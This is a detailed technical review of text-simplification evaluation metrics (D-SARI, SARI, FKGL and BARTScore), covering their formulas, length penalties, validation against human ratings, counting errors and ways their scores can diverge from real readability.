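| 105 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | Almost 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.37 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

In the last column, the editor didn't shorten the text at all. The denominator of LP2 is then 1, so an output five tokens longer than the reference loses over 99% of its scores for keeping and deletion. Such cases are common. In *SIMSUM*, Blinova, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report that the reference is longer than the source in 29.71% of the D-Wikipedia test set. They removed pairs in which it was more than five words longer, partly because many of these were errors, but they note that a simple text can also be longer because it explains a difficult idea. Newsela's two least simplified levels are also slightly longer on average than the original articles, at least among the articles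 of up to 1,000 words that Sun and colleagues used.

The length of a D-Wikipedia reference can also be a poor target because the two Wikipedias are written separately. Sun and colleagues reproduce a pair of articles on the Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee in which the reference has several sentences about his birthplace, education and family that have no counterpart in the source. A faithful simplification of the source need not be as long as this reference.

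LP2 also does not reduce the addition score, so a long output keeps all the credit its extra words earned there. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) explains why this matters when a model is trained to maximize SARI. Extra text could lower the model's deletion score, but it also gave the model more chances to match words that the editor added or kept. The project therefore multiplied the whole reward by a length penalty, which applies once an output is more than five words longer than the reference. D-SARI penalizes long outputs without this five-word tolerance, but only in two of its three parts.

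### Counting sentences and references

SLP is milder than the length penalties. The difference between two sentence counts is always smaller than the larger count, so SLP can't fall below exp(−1), or 0.37. It penalizes extra and missing sentences alike, so splitting sentences helps only until the output has as many as the reference. If the reference has four sentences and a system splits the same content into eight, SLP lowers the score for keeping by 39%, even if the shorter sentences are easier to read.

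SLP and LP2 together are fairly effective against repetition. If a system printed the good rewrite of the Marengo article twice, the output would have 36 tokens and four sentences. LP2 and SLP would both be 0.61, which would multiply the score for keeping by 0.37 and the score for deletion by 0.61.

SARI accepts several references, but D-SARI's formulas use single numbers for *R* and *R_S*, so a researcher with more than one reference must decide how to set them. Suppose the Marengo article had one reference of 17 tokens and another of 30, and a system produced 24 tokens. Compared with the shorter reference, the output is too long, and an LP2 of 0.83 lowers its keeping and deletion scores. Compared with the longer one, it is too short, and an LP1 of 0.78 lowers its addition score. If the researcher uses the average reference length, the output has almost no length penalty.

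Another option is to score the output against each reference separately and take the highest score. *Adapting Sentence-Level Automatic Metrics for Document-Level Simplification Evaluation* (Maddela and Alva-Manchego, 2025) does this for its own document scores, which are computed by matching related sentences and averaging a sentence-level score over the matches. The same approach would work for D-SARI, but it would give higher values than averaging over references, so papers need to report which method they used.

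### The 2021 validation

Sun and colleagues tested D-SARI on 100 article pairs from D-Wikipedia and the outputs of four systems, all of which predate the large language models of the following years:

- Transformer, a standard neural network that they trained on D-Wikipedia
- SUC, which simplifies one sentence at a time with its neighbours as context, and whose outputs they joined together
- BertSumextabs, a summarization system that they trained on D-Wikipedia
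- BART, the language model that BARTScore uses, here trained to write simplifications

Three crowd-workers rated the outputs on five scales, four for single qualities and one for overall simplicity, which the paper calls O-simplicity. An output gets a high O-simplicity rating only if it is simpler than the source, reads smoothly and keeps the main meaning. Sun and colleagues added this scale because a system could simplify the first sentence of an article, delete the rest, and still get a high rating on a scale for simplicity alone.

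The Spearman correlations with the ratings are below. The signs for FKGL and output length are reversed, so a positive number means that people gave higher ratings to outputs with a lower grade level or fewer words.

| Measure | Simple words | Simple structure | Meaning | Grammar | Overall simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SARI | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| SARI | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
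| BLEU | −0.14 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| FKGL, reversed | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.63 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Output length, reversed | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.56 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

D-SARI correlates best with overall simplicity, but its lead over SARI is small (0.42 against 0.36), and the paper reports no significance test. As a rough check, if the 400 outputs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for D-SARI's correlation would be about 0.34 to 0.50, which includes SARI's. The real interval is wider because the outputs come in groups of four from the same article. A test that compared the two scores output by output might still have found a reliable difference, because both were calculated on the same texts.

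FKGL agrees much better than D-SARI with the ratings for simple words and simple structure, but its correlation with meaning is −0.63. Output length correlates with the ratings in nearly the same way, probably because the program that computed FKGL treated each article as one sentence. The texts were all in lower case, which may have caused the error. On a set of Newsela articles, the paper reports an FKGL of 343.42 for SUC, which would require sentences of more than 800 words on average. Blinova and colleagues later reported 8.14 for a BART model on a cleaned version of D-Wikipedia, while the 2021 paper reports 31.90 for BART on the original version. The FKGL correlations therefore show mainly that raters found short articles simple and thought that they lost meaning, and are little evidence of how FKGL performs when sentences are counted correctly.

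D-SARI has a milder form of the same problem. Its correlation with meaning is −0.30, compared with −0.22 for SARI, so the penalties slightly increased the score's tendency to favour outputs that lose content.

### What the penalties did to the four systems

The averages for each system show more clearly which systems the penalties affect. The automatic scores below cover the whole test set of about 8,000 pairs, while the ratings and output lengths come from the 100 sampled pairs.

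| System | Words per output | SARI | D-SARI | Meaning | Overall simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertSumextabs | 44 | 47.39 | 39.88 | 3.60 | 3.62 |
| BART | 86 | 48.34 | 37.24 | 4.23 | 3.59 |
| Transformer | 58 | 44.46 | 37.38 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| SUC | 194 | 34.13 | 12.92 | 4.57 | 2.63 |

The references average 81 words. BART's outputs came closest to that length on average, while BertSumextabs's were barely half as long as the references. Even so, the penalties lowered BART's score by 11.1 points and BertSumextabs's by only 7.5. Most of the difference comes from the deletion component, where BART lost 15.3 points and BertSumextabs 4.9. A model whose average length is near the target can still produce many outputs that are too long, which D-SARI penalizes heavily, while outputs that are too short lose little.

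This also affects the ranking of the four systems. D-SARI puts BertSumextabs first, as the raters did, though they preferred it to BART by only 0.03 points out of 5. D-SARI then places Transformer just ahead of BART, although the raters scored BART 0.8 points higher. SARI puts BART ahead of BertSumextabs but otherwise matches the human order. For these systems, SARI's ranking is arguably closer to the human one, even though its scores correlate less with human ratings across individual outputs.

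Transformer's output for the article on Vajpayee shows why its ratings were low. It calls him Amar Prasad, puts him in the wrong party and describes him as India's first prime minister. The output is short and uses simple sentences, and a length penalty can't detect these factual errors.

A second set of results, on Newsela's easiest level, shows how little D-SARI penalizes outputs that are far too short. Transformer, BertSumextabs and BART were trained on D-Wikipedia, where simple articles average 79 words, but these Newsela references average 555. All three had BLEU scores below 1, which suggests that they wrote only a small fraction of the required length. The penalties lowered their scores by between 1.4 and 3.7 points each. SUC, which tends to keep most of the source, had the highest SARI of the four at 38.37, but its D-SARI was 5.80, by far the lowest. Sun and colleagues didn't collect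 ratings for these outputs, so it is unclear which ranking readers would have preferred. D-SARI's lighter penalty for short outputs than for long ones also matters for prompted language models, which often return short versions of long articles.

Blinova and colleagues report a case in which the penalties probably helped. On their cleaned D-Wikipedia test set, a summarization model called BRIO scored higher than BART on SARI (48.24 to 47.05) but lower on D-SARI (29.86 to 38.13). Two expert raters answered yes-or-no questions about 50 outputs from each system. They found the two systems' outputs about equally simple, but judged 90% of BART's factually correct and only 42% of BRIO's. D-SARI doesn't measure factual accuracy, so it may have ranked the more accurate system higher for unrelated reasons.

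### Later tests of D-SARI

Maddela and Alva-Manchego compared the scores again on the 2021 ratings, including the human references as a fifth system and using Pearson correlation. For simplicity, the correlation was 0.414 for D-SARI and 0.386 for SARI, a smaller gap than in the earlier analysis. For meaning, it was −0.138 for D-SARI and −0.023 for SARI. D-SARI was slightly better for simplicity and slightly worse for meaning in both analyses, but they used the same raters and the same 100 articles, so the second is a check on the method and adds no new evidence about readers.

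They also tested the scores in a way that doesn't depend on ratings. They took 60 simplifications of news articles by ChatGPT, damaged each one in several ways, and counted how often a score ranked the damaged version below the original:

| Change to the text | SARI | D-SARI |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 20% of sentences removed | 53 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Two sentences added from the same article | 27 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
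| Two sentences added from another article | 38 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Replaced by the source, with 10% of sentences reworded | 26 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

D-SARI was much better at detecting unwanted additions, which increase a text's length and number of sentences. It was also somewhat better at detecting near-copies of the source. But when the researchers removed the longest sentences, which probably contained important information, D-SARI gave the damaged version an equal or higher score in 34 of 60 cases. One likely reason is that many of ChatGPT's versions were longer than the reference, so removing sentences brought them closer to its length and reduced the penalty.

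## FKGL: estimating a school grade from word and sentence length

FKGL estimates a US school grade using only sentence length and syllables per word, so a system can improve its score without making the text clearer.

### From Navy manuals to a formula

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, trace the formula to Rudolf Flesch's 1943 doctoral dissertation. Flesch's better-known Reading Ease score of 1948 already used sentence length and syllable counts. Both drew on reading tests for children in grades 3 to 7. Reading Ease gives easier texts higher scores, and users needed a table to convert a score into a grade.

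Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation Of New Readability Formulas*, refitted the score for the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many recruits. They tested 531 enlisted people, most of them recent high school graduates. Each person took a standard reading test to determine their reading grade, then tried to fill in every fifth word, which had been blanked out, in nine of 18 passages from the manuals. The researchers set a passage's difficulty at the grade where half of the readers could restore at least 35% of the missing words. The 18 passages ranged from grade 5.5 to grade 16.3.

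Multiple regression then supplied the weights that best predicted these grades from the two averages:

FKGL = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Although 531 people took the tests, the regression had only 18 data points, one for each passage. Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate to within one grade level, but their own results suggest a larger error. A hand comparison of the measured and predicted grades gives an average miss of 2.1 grades, and the prediction is within one grade for only five of the 18 passages. These are the passages that the formula was fitted to, so the error on new texts is probably larger. Some of the misses are easy to understand:

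| Passage | Measured grade | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Types of fiber rope | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Preheating metal for welding | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| When to salute | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| The role of the sailor | 5.5 | 8.4 |

The formula takes no account of what readers already know. The rope passage is full of short words used in senses few recruits would have known, as in "bolt ropes" and "bull ropes", but all of them were familiar with saluting.

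The easiest passage used to derive the formula was at grade 5.5. Simplification systems often produce text that scores lower, and for those outputs the formula extrapolates beyond the texts and readers it was based on.

### A worked example

The sentence "The committee postponed its decision because the evidence was incomplete" has 10 words and 20 syllables, so

FKGL = 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 11.9

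The table compares it with four other versions:

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee postponed its decision because the evidence was incomplete. | 10 | 1 | 20 | 11.9 |
| The committee postponed its decision. The evidence was incomplete. | 9 | 2 | 18 | 9.8 |
| The committee postponed. Its decision because. The evidence was incomplete. | 10 | 3 | 20 | 9.3 |
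| The group put off its choice because it did not have all the facts. | 14 | 1 | 15 | 2.5 |
| The bench stayed the writ for want of proof. | 9 | 1 | 9 | −0.3 |

Replacing "because" with a full stop lowers the grade by two, but the reader must then guess that the missing evidence caused the delay. The third version is nonsense and scores even lower. This result comes from the 1975 counting rules, which treat sentence fragments as sentences, and not from a programming error. Kincaid and colleagues knew that the measure was easy to manipulate, and remarked that a writer can cut sentences in two.

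The fourth version is a real simplification. It has the longest sentence of the five, but nearly all its words have one syllable, and the formula weights word length heavily. Removing one syllable from every ten words lowers the grade by 1.18, about as much as shortening the average sentence by three words. The last version shows that syllable count is a weak measure of difficulty. It means that a court suspended an order because there was too little evidence. Many adults would find it harder than the first sentence, yet its grade is below zero.

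The lowest possible FKGL score is 0.39 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −3.40, for a text with one word per sentence and one syllable per word. There is no highest score because a sentence can always be longer. A sentence of 100 words with an average of 1.5 syllables per word scores 41.1, which corresponds to no school grade.

### Lowering the grade with random full stops

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how easily a system could exploit these properties. They took the outputs of five simplification systems on Newsela sentences, all built by 2017, and altered them in six ways that no reader would welcome. They altered between 10% and 100% of the sentences, repeated each experiment 100 times and averaged the results. For a system called Dress-Ls, altering every sentence had these effects, with BLEU and SARI on a scale from 0 to 100:

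| Change to every sentence | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| Insert a full stop at a random place | 1.42 | 19.5 | 36.1 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 19.8 | 36.0 |
| Insert "the" at a random place | 5.19 | 19.9 | 36.2 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 19.9 | 36.1 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 20.5 | 36.2 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 17.1 | 36.0 |

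Most of the effect of the full stops follows from the formula. Dress-Ls's sentences averaged 14.4 words, and cutting each of them in two lowers the grade by 2.8. Inserting "the" raised the grade slightly, because the extra word lengthened the sentence and lowered the average number of syllables per word only a little.

Even a small change could alter a ranking. Dress-Ls had the best BLEU and SARI of the five systems but not the best FKGL. Inserting a random full stop in one sentence out of ten lowered its grade to 4.54, which would have put it first on FKGL too. Its BLEU fell only from 23.7 to 23.3, so it would still have led on BLEU, and its SARI hardly changed. Reporting SARI alongside FKGL therefore does little to guard against this kind of damage. Tanprasert and Kauchak point out that they designed the changes to exploit FKGL, so the stability of the other two scores isn't evidence that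 they are reliable.

A system can improve its FKGL score by accident when it breaks sentences badly or drops long words that it can't replace. In *BLESS*, Kew, Chi and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in language models. They compared 44 models on ASSET, Newsela and Med-EASI, and examined 300 outputs by hand, 75 for each of four scores, taken from the top five systems on that score. One researcher judged the outputs and another checked the judgements.

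| Outputs from the top five systems by | Accepted as a simplification | Meaning kept | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| SARI | 72% | 68% | 8% |
| BERTScore | 63% | 84% | 3% |
| LENS | 77% | 77% | 3% |

BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts, and LENS is a model trained on human ratings of simplifications. None of the 75 outputs chosen using FKGL had split a sentence, and only 15% had replaced difficult words with easier ones, so their low grades seldom came from the operations an editor would use. The sample is small, the models are old, and some of the weaker ones repeated themselves or copied the prompt. The result is still useful evidence about FKGL, because the systems with the best FKGL scores produced mostly unusable outputs.

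Tanprasert and Kauchak conclude that researchers should stop using FKGL to evaluate simplification. They recommend reporting its two components separately, along with the share of sentences the system split, to describe what the system did. They also cite a 2018 comparison of 30 measures in which the components agreed better with human judgement than FKGL did.

In their own data, the components of FKGL help explain the scores. A system called Hybrid had a lower FKGL than Dress-Ls, 4.78 against 5.02. Its sentences averaged 12.4 words, compared with 23.1 in the source, but its words averaged 1.33 syllables, hardly fewer than the source's 1.35. Hybrid also never split a sentence, so it must have reached its low grade mainly by deleting text. Dress-Ls produced somewhat longer sentences but used shorter words, averaging 1.28 syllables, closer to the human editors' 1.26.

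### The case for keeping FKGL

Kincaid and colleagues designed the formula for text by competent human writers, and it does track a real difference in such text. Tanprasert and Kauchak report an average FKGL of 9.3 for the Newsela source sentences and 4.3 for the editors' versions. FKGL is also useful because it needs no reference, and there usually isn't one when people use a simplification system in practice. And shorter sentences help readers who struggle with long ones, even if the score leaves out everything else.

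The objection about broken sentences is also somewhat weaker now. Xu and colleagues noted in 2016 that FKGL assumes well-formed text, so it is not enough on its own to judge a machine's output. Systems at the time often wrote ungrammatical sentences, but current language models rarely do. FKGL is a reasonable summary of sentence and word length when the output is fluent and someone has separately checked its meaning.

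FKGL is also based on a correlation that may not be causal. In the Navy's passages, short sentences and short words went together with easier reading, but the writers had not chosen them to lower a score. They may have used short sentences when the subject was simple. If a system shortens the sentences but leaves the subject just as difficult, comprehension may not improve as much as the formula predicts. Tanprasert and Kauchak note that nobody has shown that FKGL affects comprehension. The risk is greatest when someone instructs or trains a model to reach a low grade, because this pushes the model to change exactly the two things that the formula measures.

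### Counting sentences, syllables and punctuation

Programs all use the same formula, but they count sentences, words and syllables differently. Miscounting sentences can cause by far the largest errors. In an extreme case, Sun and colleagues reported an FKGL of 343.42 for SUC on Newsela, apparently because their program treated each article as one sentence.

Their results on D-Wikipedia show the same error. The implied sentence lengths in this table assume an average of 1.5 syllables per word:

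| System | FKGL | Implied words per sentence | Average words in a whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.83 | 40 | 58 |
| BertSumextabs | 18.32 | 42 | 44 |
| BART | 31.90 | 76 | 86 |
| SUC | 59.31 | 147 | 194 |

The implied sentence lengths are close to the lengths of whole outputs, and some difference is expected because the last column includes punctuation marks and covers only a sample of 100 articles. On Newsela, the implied sentences are about as long as a whole source article, which also fits because SUC kept most of each article. If SUC's sentences on D-Wikipedia were as long as the source sentences, which average 28.8 words, the correct grade would be about 13.

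The lower-case text is a likely cause because many programs check for a capital letter after a full stop to distinguish the end of a sentence from an abbreviation. According to Quantargo's help page for *nsentence*, a sentence counter in the programming language R, the function gives wrong results on lower-case text and displays a warning when it detects any. Sun and colleagues used a different program, textstat, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A grade above 20 is still a good reason to check the sentence count before drawing conclusions about a system.

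Smaller errors are harder to notice. The grades that Tanprasert and Kauchak print match what a program would give if it dropped the decimals from the average sentence length. Dress-Ls averages 14.39 words per sentence and 1.284 syllables per word, which gives a grade of 5.17, but rounding 14.39 down to 14 gives the printed 5.02. This would also explain an odd result for another system, EncDecA. Inserting "the" into 10% of its sentences raised its grade from 5.76 to 6.13, while inserting it into all of them raised the grade only to 5.96. The average sentence length was originally 16.99 words, so a few extra words took it past 17, which would add 0.39 to the grade at once.

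Syllable counters usually follow spelling rules. The small library textmetrics counts groups of neighbouring vowels and subtracts one for a silent "e" at the end of a word. This rule gives "rhythm" one syllable and "postponed" three, though both have two. The extra syllable in "postponed" raises the committee sentence's grade from 11.9 to 13.1. One error hardly matters in a long text, but a rule that miscounts past-tense verbs will do so throughout, which affects a news story more than a set of instructions.

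Programs also differ in how they treat punctuation. By default, textstat removes it before counting words, according to its documentation, *Calculate statistical features from text*. Xu and colleagues instead counted each punctuation mark as a one-syllable word, because they were using the formula to tune a program and wanted to keep that program from deleting punctuation. Under their rule, the committee sentence scores 11.2, the two-sentence version 8.0 and the nonsensical version 7.0. Extra full stops therefore lower the score more than before, since each one shortens the sentences and also counts as an easy word.

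Finally, researchers can average the grades of individual texts or pool all the texts and compute a single grade. Suppose one output is a sentence of 30 words and another has six sentences of five words each. The mean of the two average sentence lengths is 17.5 words, but pooling gives 60 words in seven sentences, or 8.6 words per sentence. If the words in both outputs are equally long, the two methods differ by 3.5 grades. As with SARI, scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same program and the same method of averaging.

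### The lowest grade or the right one

Papers usually mark FKGL with a downward arrow and rank the system with the lowest grade as best. Besides the problem with Newsela's levels that Cripwell and colleagues raised, a very low grade can mean that a system has removed too much. The alternative is to favor the output whose grade is closest to a target, such as the references' grade or a level the user requested.

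The choice can reverse a result. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to simplify summaries of medical research in two ways. In the plan-guided method, the model chose an operation for each sentence, such as rephrasing, splitting or deleting, and then carried it out. In the summary-guided method, it summarized the whole document and then used that summary to guide the simplification.

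| Test set | Source | Human reference | Plan-guided | Summary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 aligned abstracts | 13.54 | 11.73 | 7.77 | 9.56 |
| 217 plain-language summaries | 13.29 | 11.28 | 7.82 | 9.94 |

The plan-guided method has the lowest grade on both test sets, which makes it the better method if the aim is the lowest grade. If the aim is to match the references, the summary-guided method is better, because its grades differ from theirs by 2.2 and 1.3, compared with 4.0 and 3.5 for the plan-guided method. The paper treats the lower grades as improved readability. But both methods deleted more than the human writers did, and on the larger test set their outputs were about half as long as the source, while the references kept 72% of its length. Part of the difference in grade may come from medical terms and qualifications that the model left out and the human writers kept.

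Matching the references isn't always the right aim either. A grade of 11 or 12 is high for a text meant for the general public, and an accurate version at grade 8 would serve some patients better. The references show what one group of writers did under its own instructions, and they may not suit the readers a system is meant to help.

A requested grade level identifies the intended reader, but using it as the target relies more on the formula's accuracy. An FKGL of 5.0 doesn't establish that fifth-graders can read a text written for them, given how far the formula missed on the Navy's own passages. Comparing an output with a reference on the same subject is safer in this respect, because technical words that distort one grade will often distort the other in the same direction.

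With either target, researchers should calculate how far each output is from it before averaging. Suppose two references are both at grade 7, and a system produces one output at grade 4 and another at grade 10. The system's average is grade 7, although both outputs miss by three grades. The tables in most papers show only the average grade, so a reader can't tell whether a system adjusts to its target or makes errors that cancel out.

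### Texts in other languages

Kincaid and colleagues fitted the weights to English, and languages differ in how many syllables their words have. Suppose an English text averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, which gives a grade of 8.0. A translation into a language that adds more grammatical endings to its words might average 12 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word, and would score 12.7 even if native readers found it equally easy. FKGL grades therefore can't be used to compare systems working in different languages. Within a single language other than English, FKGL may still rank texts sensibly, but its grades have no established meaning and it may weight word length and sentence length incorrectly.

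Software made for English can add further errors. The textmetrics rule first removes every character that isn't an unaccented Latin letter, so the French word "été" loses both its vowels and counts as one syllable instead of two. A word in Russian or Arabic script loses all its letters and also counts as one syllable. For a text in such a script, the formula reduces to 0.39 × (words / sentences) − 3.79, which depends only on sentence length. A children's story and a legal contract would both get a grade of 4.0 if they averaged 20 words per sentence.

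Researchers have developed separate formulas for several languages. textacy's *Text Statistics* lists several, including the Gulpease index for Italian, the Wiener Sachtextformel for German and an index for Arabic. According to textacy, the Arabic index uses the number of characters and the average lengths of words and sentences, so it needs no syllable count. These formulas fit their languages better than FKGL does, but they also measure only surface features of a text, and a system could lower most of their scores with the same misplaced full stops.

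## BARTScore: how probable one text is given another

BARTScore is the only one of the four scores that uses a language model, so it can give a high score to a synonym that SARI and D-SARI would count as an error. But it also gives higher scores to more probable text, and the most probable text is often a copy of the original.

### How BART assigns probabilities

BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in one text and produces another. Facebook researchers released it in 2019. They trained it to restore text that had words missing or sentences out of order. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, the model has to fill a gap in a sentence about what plants create through photosynthesis, which takes some knowledge of plants as well as grammar.

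The model's encoder turns the first text into a set of numbers. Its decoder then works through the second text from left to right. At each position, the decoder uses those numbers and all the earlier tokens in the second text to give each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The program computes a score by going through the second text one token at a time and looking up the probability BART gives each token. It follows the existing text even when a token is improbable, so BART doesn't generate any text.

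### The formula and a worked example

Let *x* be the first text and *y* the second, with *m* tokens *y_1* to *y_m*. The score is

BARTScore = (1 / *m*) × sum over *t* from 1 to *m* of log *p*(*y_t* | *y_1* … *y_(t−1)*, *x*)

where log is the natural logarithm. Yuan and colleagues print the general formula as a weighted sum and give every token the same weight. They also tried ignoring common words and giving rarer words more weight, but neither worked better. Their program, *bart_score.py*, divides the sum by the number of tokens. Without that step a long text would almost always score lower than a short one, because every token adds a negative number.

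Suppose the source is "The committee postponed its decision" and the output is "It delayed the decision". The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| delayed | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| the | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| decision | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Average | | −1.15 |

"The" has a low probability because the source has "its" in that position, and "decision" has a high one because it repeats the source. If the system instead writes "choice", which is shorter and easier, the last probability might fall to 0.05, whose logarithm is −3.00. The score would then drop by 0.69 to −1.84, even though simplification calls for this kind of change. The geometric mean probability per token would halve, from 0.32 to 0.16.

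*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists the actual log probability of each token in a faulty translation as a program corrects it step by step. The reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday."

| Version | BARTScore |
|---|---|
| Jerry went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday. | −3.81 |
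| Mike went to the bookstore happily with friend Friday. | −2.85 |
| Mike went to the bookstore with friend Friday. | −1.89 |
| Mike went to the bookstore with my friend Thursday. | −1.24 |

The score rises with each correction. "Jerry" had a log probability of −15.90, or a probability of about one in eight million, and "happily" had −13.21. Correct words can also lower the score. "Mike" has a log probability of −4.44, or a probability of 1.2%, although the reference begins with that name. The value for "friend" depends heavily on the word before it, and rises from −4.78 to −0.10 when that word is "my".

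The ten tokens in the last version, including the full stop, average −1.48, but the printed score is −1.24, which matches dividing their total by 12. The program probably also counts the markers that BART places at the start and end of a text, which are almost certain and so add almost nothing to the total. This raises the scores of short texts slightly and makes no practical difference for an article.

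An error changes BARTScore less in a longer text. Correcting "Jerry" to "Mike" raised the score of this sentence by 0.96, but the same correction would raise the score of an 800-token article by only about 0.014. A long document can therefore contain a wrong name and score nearly the same as the corrected version.

### Four directions

The program takes two lists of texts and scores the second given the first. Which text goes first determines what the score measures:

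| Direction | Name in the 2021 paper | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Source to output | Faithfulness | Whether the output follows from the source, and also its fluency and coherence |
| Reference to output | Precision | Whether the output's content is also in the reference |
| Output to reference | Recall | Whether the output covers the reference's content |
| Average of the last two | F score | Overall agreement in meaning with the reference |

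The direction of scoring matters when a simplification omits content. Suppose an output simplifies the first half of an article well and leaves out the rest. Its source-to-output score can be high, because each sentence it contains follows from the source. Its output-to-reference score should be low, because BART has to predict sentences about events missing from the output.

An added explanation has the opposite effect. If a system expands "CT" to "computed tomography, a kind of X-ray scan", the extra words may be improbable given the source, which doesn't explain the term. They lower the reference-to-output score less if the editor added a similar explanation, and may even raise the output-to-reference score.

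The F score is the average of two logarithms, so a good value in one direction can offset a bad value in the other, unlike in SARI's F1. For example, −1 and −5 average −3, the same as −3 and −3.

The source-to-output direction needs no reference, so researchers using it on Newsela don't have to choose one of the four reading levels, as they do with the other directions. *bart_score.py* can score an output against each of several references and report the mean, which is the default, or the highest value. It stops if the texts in a test set have different numbers of references.

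Yuan and colleagues used the first direction for fluency, coherence and factual accuracy, the third for coverage of content, and the F score for translation. They gave no advice for simplification. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found the advice for summarization somewhat vague and tested all four directions.

### Fine-tuned and prompted versions

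A researcher also has to choose a checkpoint, which is a saved set of a model's weights. Yuan and colleagues tested three:

- BART as first released
- BART with further training on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles
- the second version with still more training on 30,000 examples from ParaBank2, a collection of paraphrases

The choice of checkpoint can change the results considerably. One test set has 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary. The original BART scored the correct summary higher in 68.4% of cases, the news-summary version in 83.6% and the paraphrase version in 78.8%. People chose correctly 83.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues say accuracy fell after paraphrase training because a summary isn't a paraphrase of its source. A simplification falls between a summary and a paraphrase, so these results don't show which checkpoint suits it better.

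The prompted version puts a short phrase between the two texts so that the second follows more naturally from the first. Yuan and colleagues collected 70 phrases for source to output, such as "in short", and 34 for comparisons with a reference, such as "in other words" and "that is to say". For most tasks they averaged the scores from all the phrases. For translation they searched for a single phrase and chose "such as", which raised the correlation with human judgements of German-to-English translations from 0.205 to 0.238. Prompts helped mainly with judgements of content. On the test of correct and incorrect summaries, they lowered the accuracy of the news-summary version from 83.6% to 79.6%.

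Scores from different directions or checkpoints are not comparable. In the instructions that accompany the code, Yuan et al. score "This is fun" given "This is interesting" and get −2.51 with the news-summary version and −2.34 with the paraphrase version. The gap was far larger when He et al. scored the same 100 human-written news summaries in several ways, with averages ranging from −1.38 (source to output, news-summary version) to −4.02 (reference to output, paraphrase version). No formula converts one scale into the other. BARTScores published without their direction and checkpoint can be used to rank the systems in the same table, but they mean little outside it.

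### The 2021 validation

Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore with human judgements on 16 datasets. They made 22 comparisons, each for one quality of the text on one dataset, and BARTScore agreed with people better than the best earlier scores in 16 of them. The datasets cover translation, summarization and data-to-text, which here means turning structured information about a hotel or restaurant into a sentence. None covers simplification, and nobody rated whether any text was easy to read.

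The table gives average rank correlations with human judgements. The translation figures use Kendall's tau, which usually gives smaller numbers than Spearman correlation.

| Task | Word overlap | BERTScore | PRISM | BARTScore, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.206 (BLEU) | 0.317 | 0.326 | 0.337 |
| Summarization | 0.194 (ROUGE-1) | 0.217 | 0.410 | 0.518 |
| Data-to-text | 0.156 (ROUGE-1) | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.270 |

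ROUGE-1 counts the single words that an output shares with a reference. PRISM, like BARTScore, uses the probability that a model assigns to a text, but its developers trained that model from scratch to paraphrase. Unlike these scores, COMET was trained on human ratings. It reached 0.339 on the translations, about the same as BARTScore.

The summarization figure is the most relevant to simplification, but it makes BARTScore look somewhat better than it is. Four of the nine ratings behind it come from one dataset of 60 articles and seven systems, and Yuan and colleagues describe the systems as easy to tell apart by quality. The correlations on that dataset are between 0.62 and 0.70, compared with 0.34 to 0.41 on SummEval, a dataset of ratings for coherence, factual accuracy, fluency and informativeness. Yuan and colleagues also chose which version to prompt by its performance on each dataset,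 which gives BARTScore a small advantage.

Results on factual accuracy varied even more. With the news-summary version, the Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.735 for one set of summaries and 0.184 for another, which a BART model had written. One BART model may assign a high probability to another's errors, which could explain part of the gap, although the two sets also came from different news collections.

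BARTScore also ranked extractive summarization systems, which copy whole sentences from the source, less accurately than systems that write their own sentences. Yuan and colleagues expected this weakness to matter less over time as fewer systems copied. But copying is still a problem for evaluating simplification, because a system can always leave a sentence unchanged if it can't confidently simplify it.

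### Closer to zero is better

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and so is the average. A score of 0 would mean that BART gave every token a probability of 1. Higher scores are better. For example, the code's instructions say that a summary with a score of −1 is better than one with −100.

Two 2025 papers on simplification indicate the opposite. Fang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Document Simplification using Multi-Agent Systems*, and Qiang and colleagues both report negative BARTScores on Newsela under a downward arrow, meaning "lower is better". The second paper's discussion contradicts its arrow. It says that the small model Gemma 2 "lags behind" and lists its "higher BARTScore (-3.90)" among its failings, but −3.90 is the lowest number in the column. If lower were better, Gemma 2 would have the best BARTScore of the eight systems, and GPT-4o,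 whose −2.54 the paper calls competitive, would be sixth.

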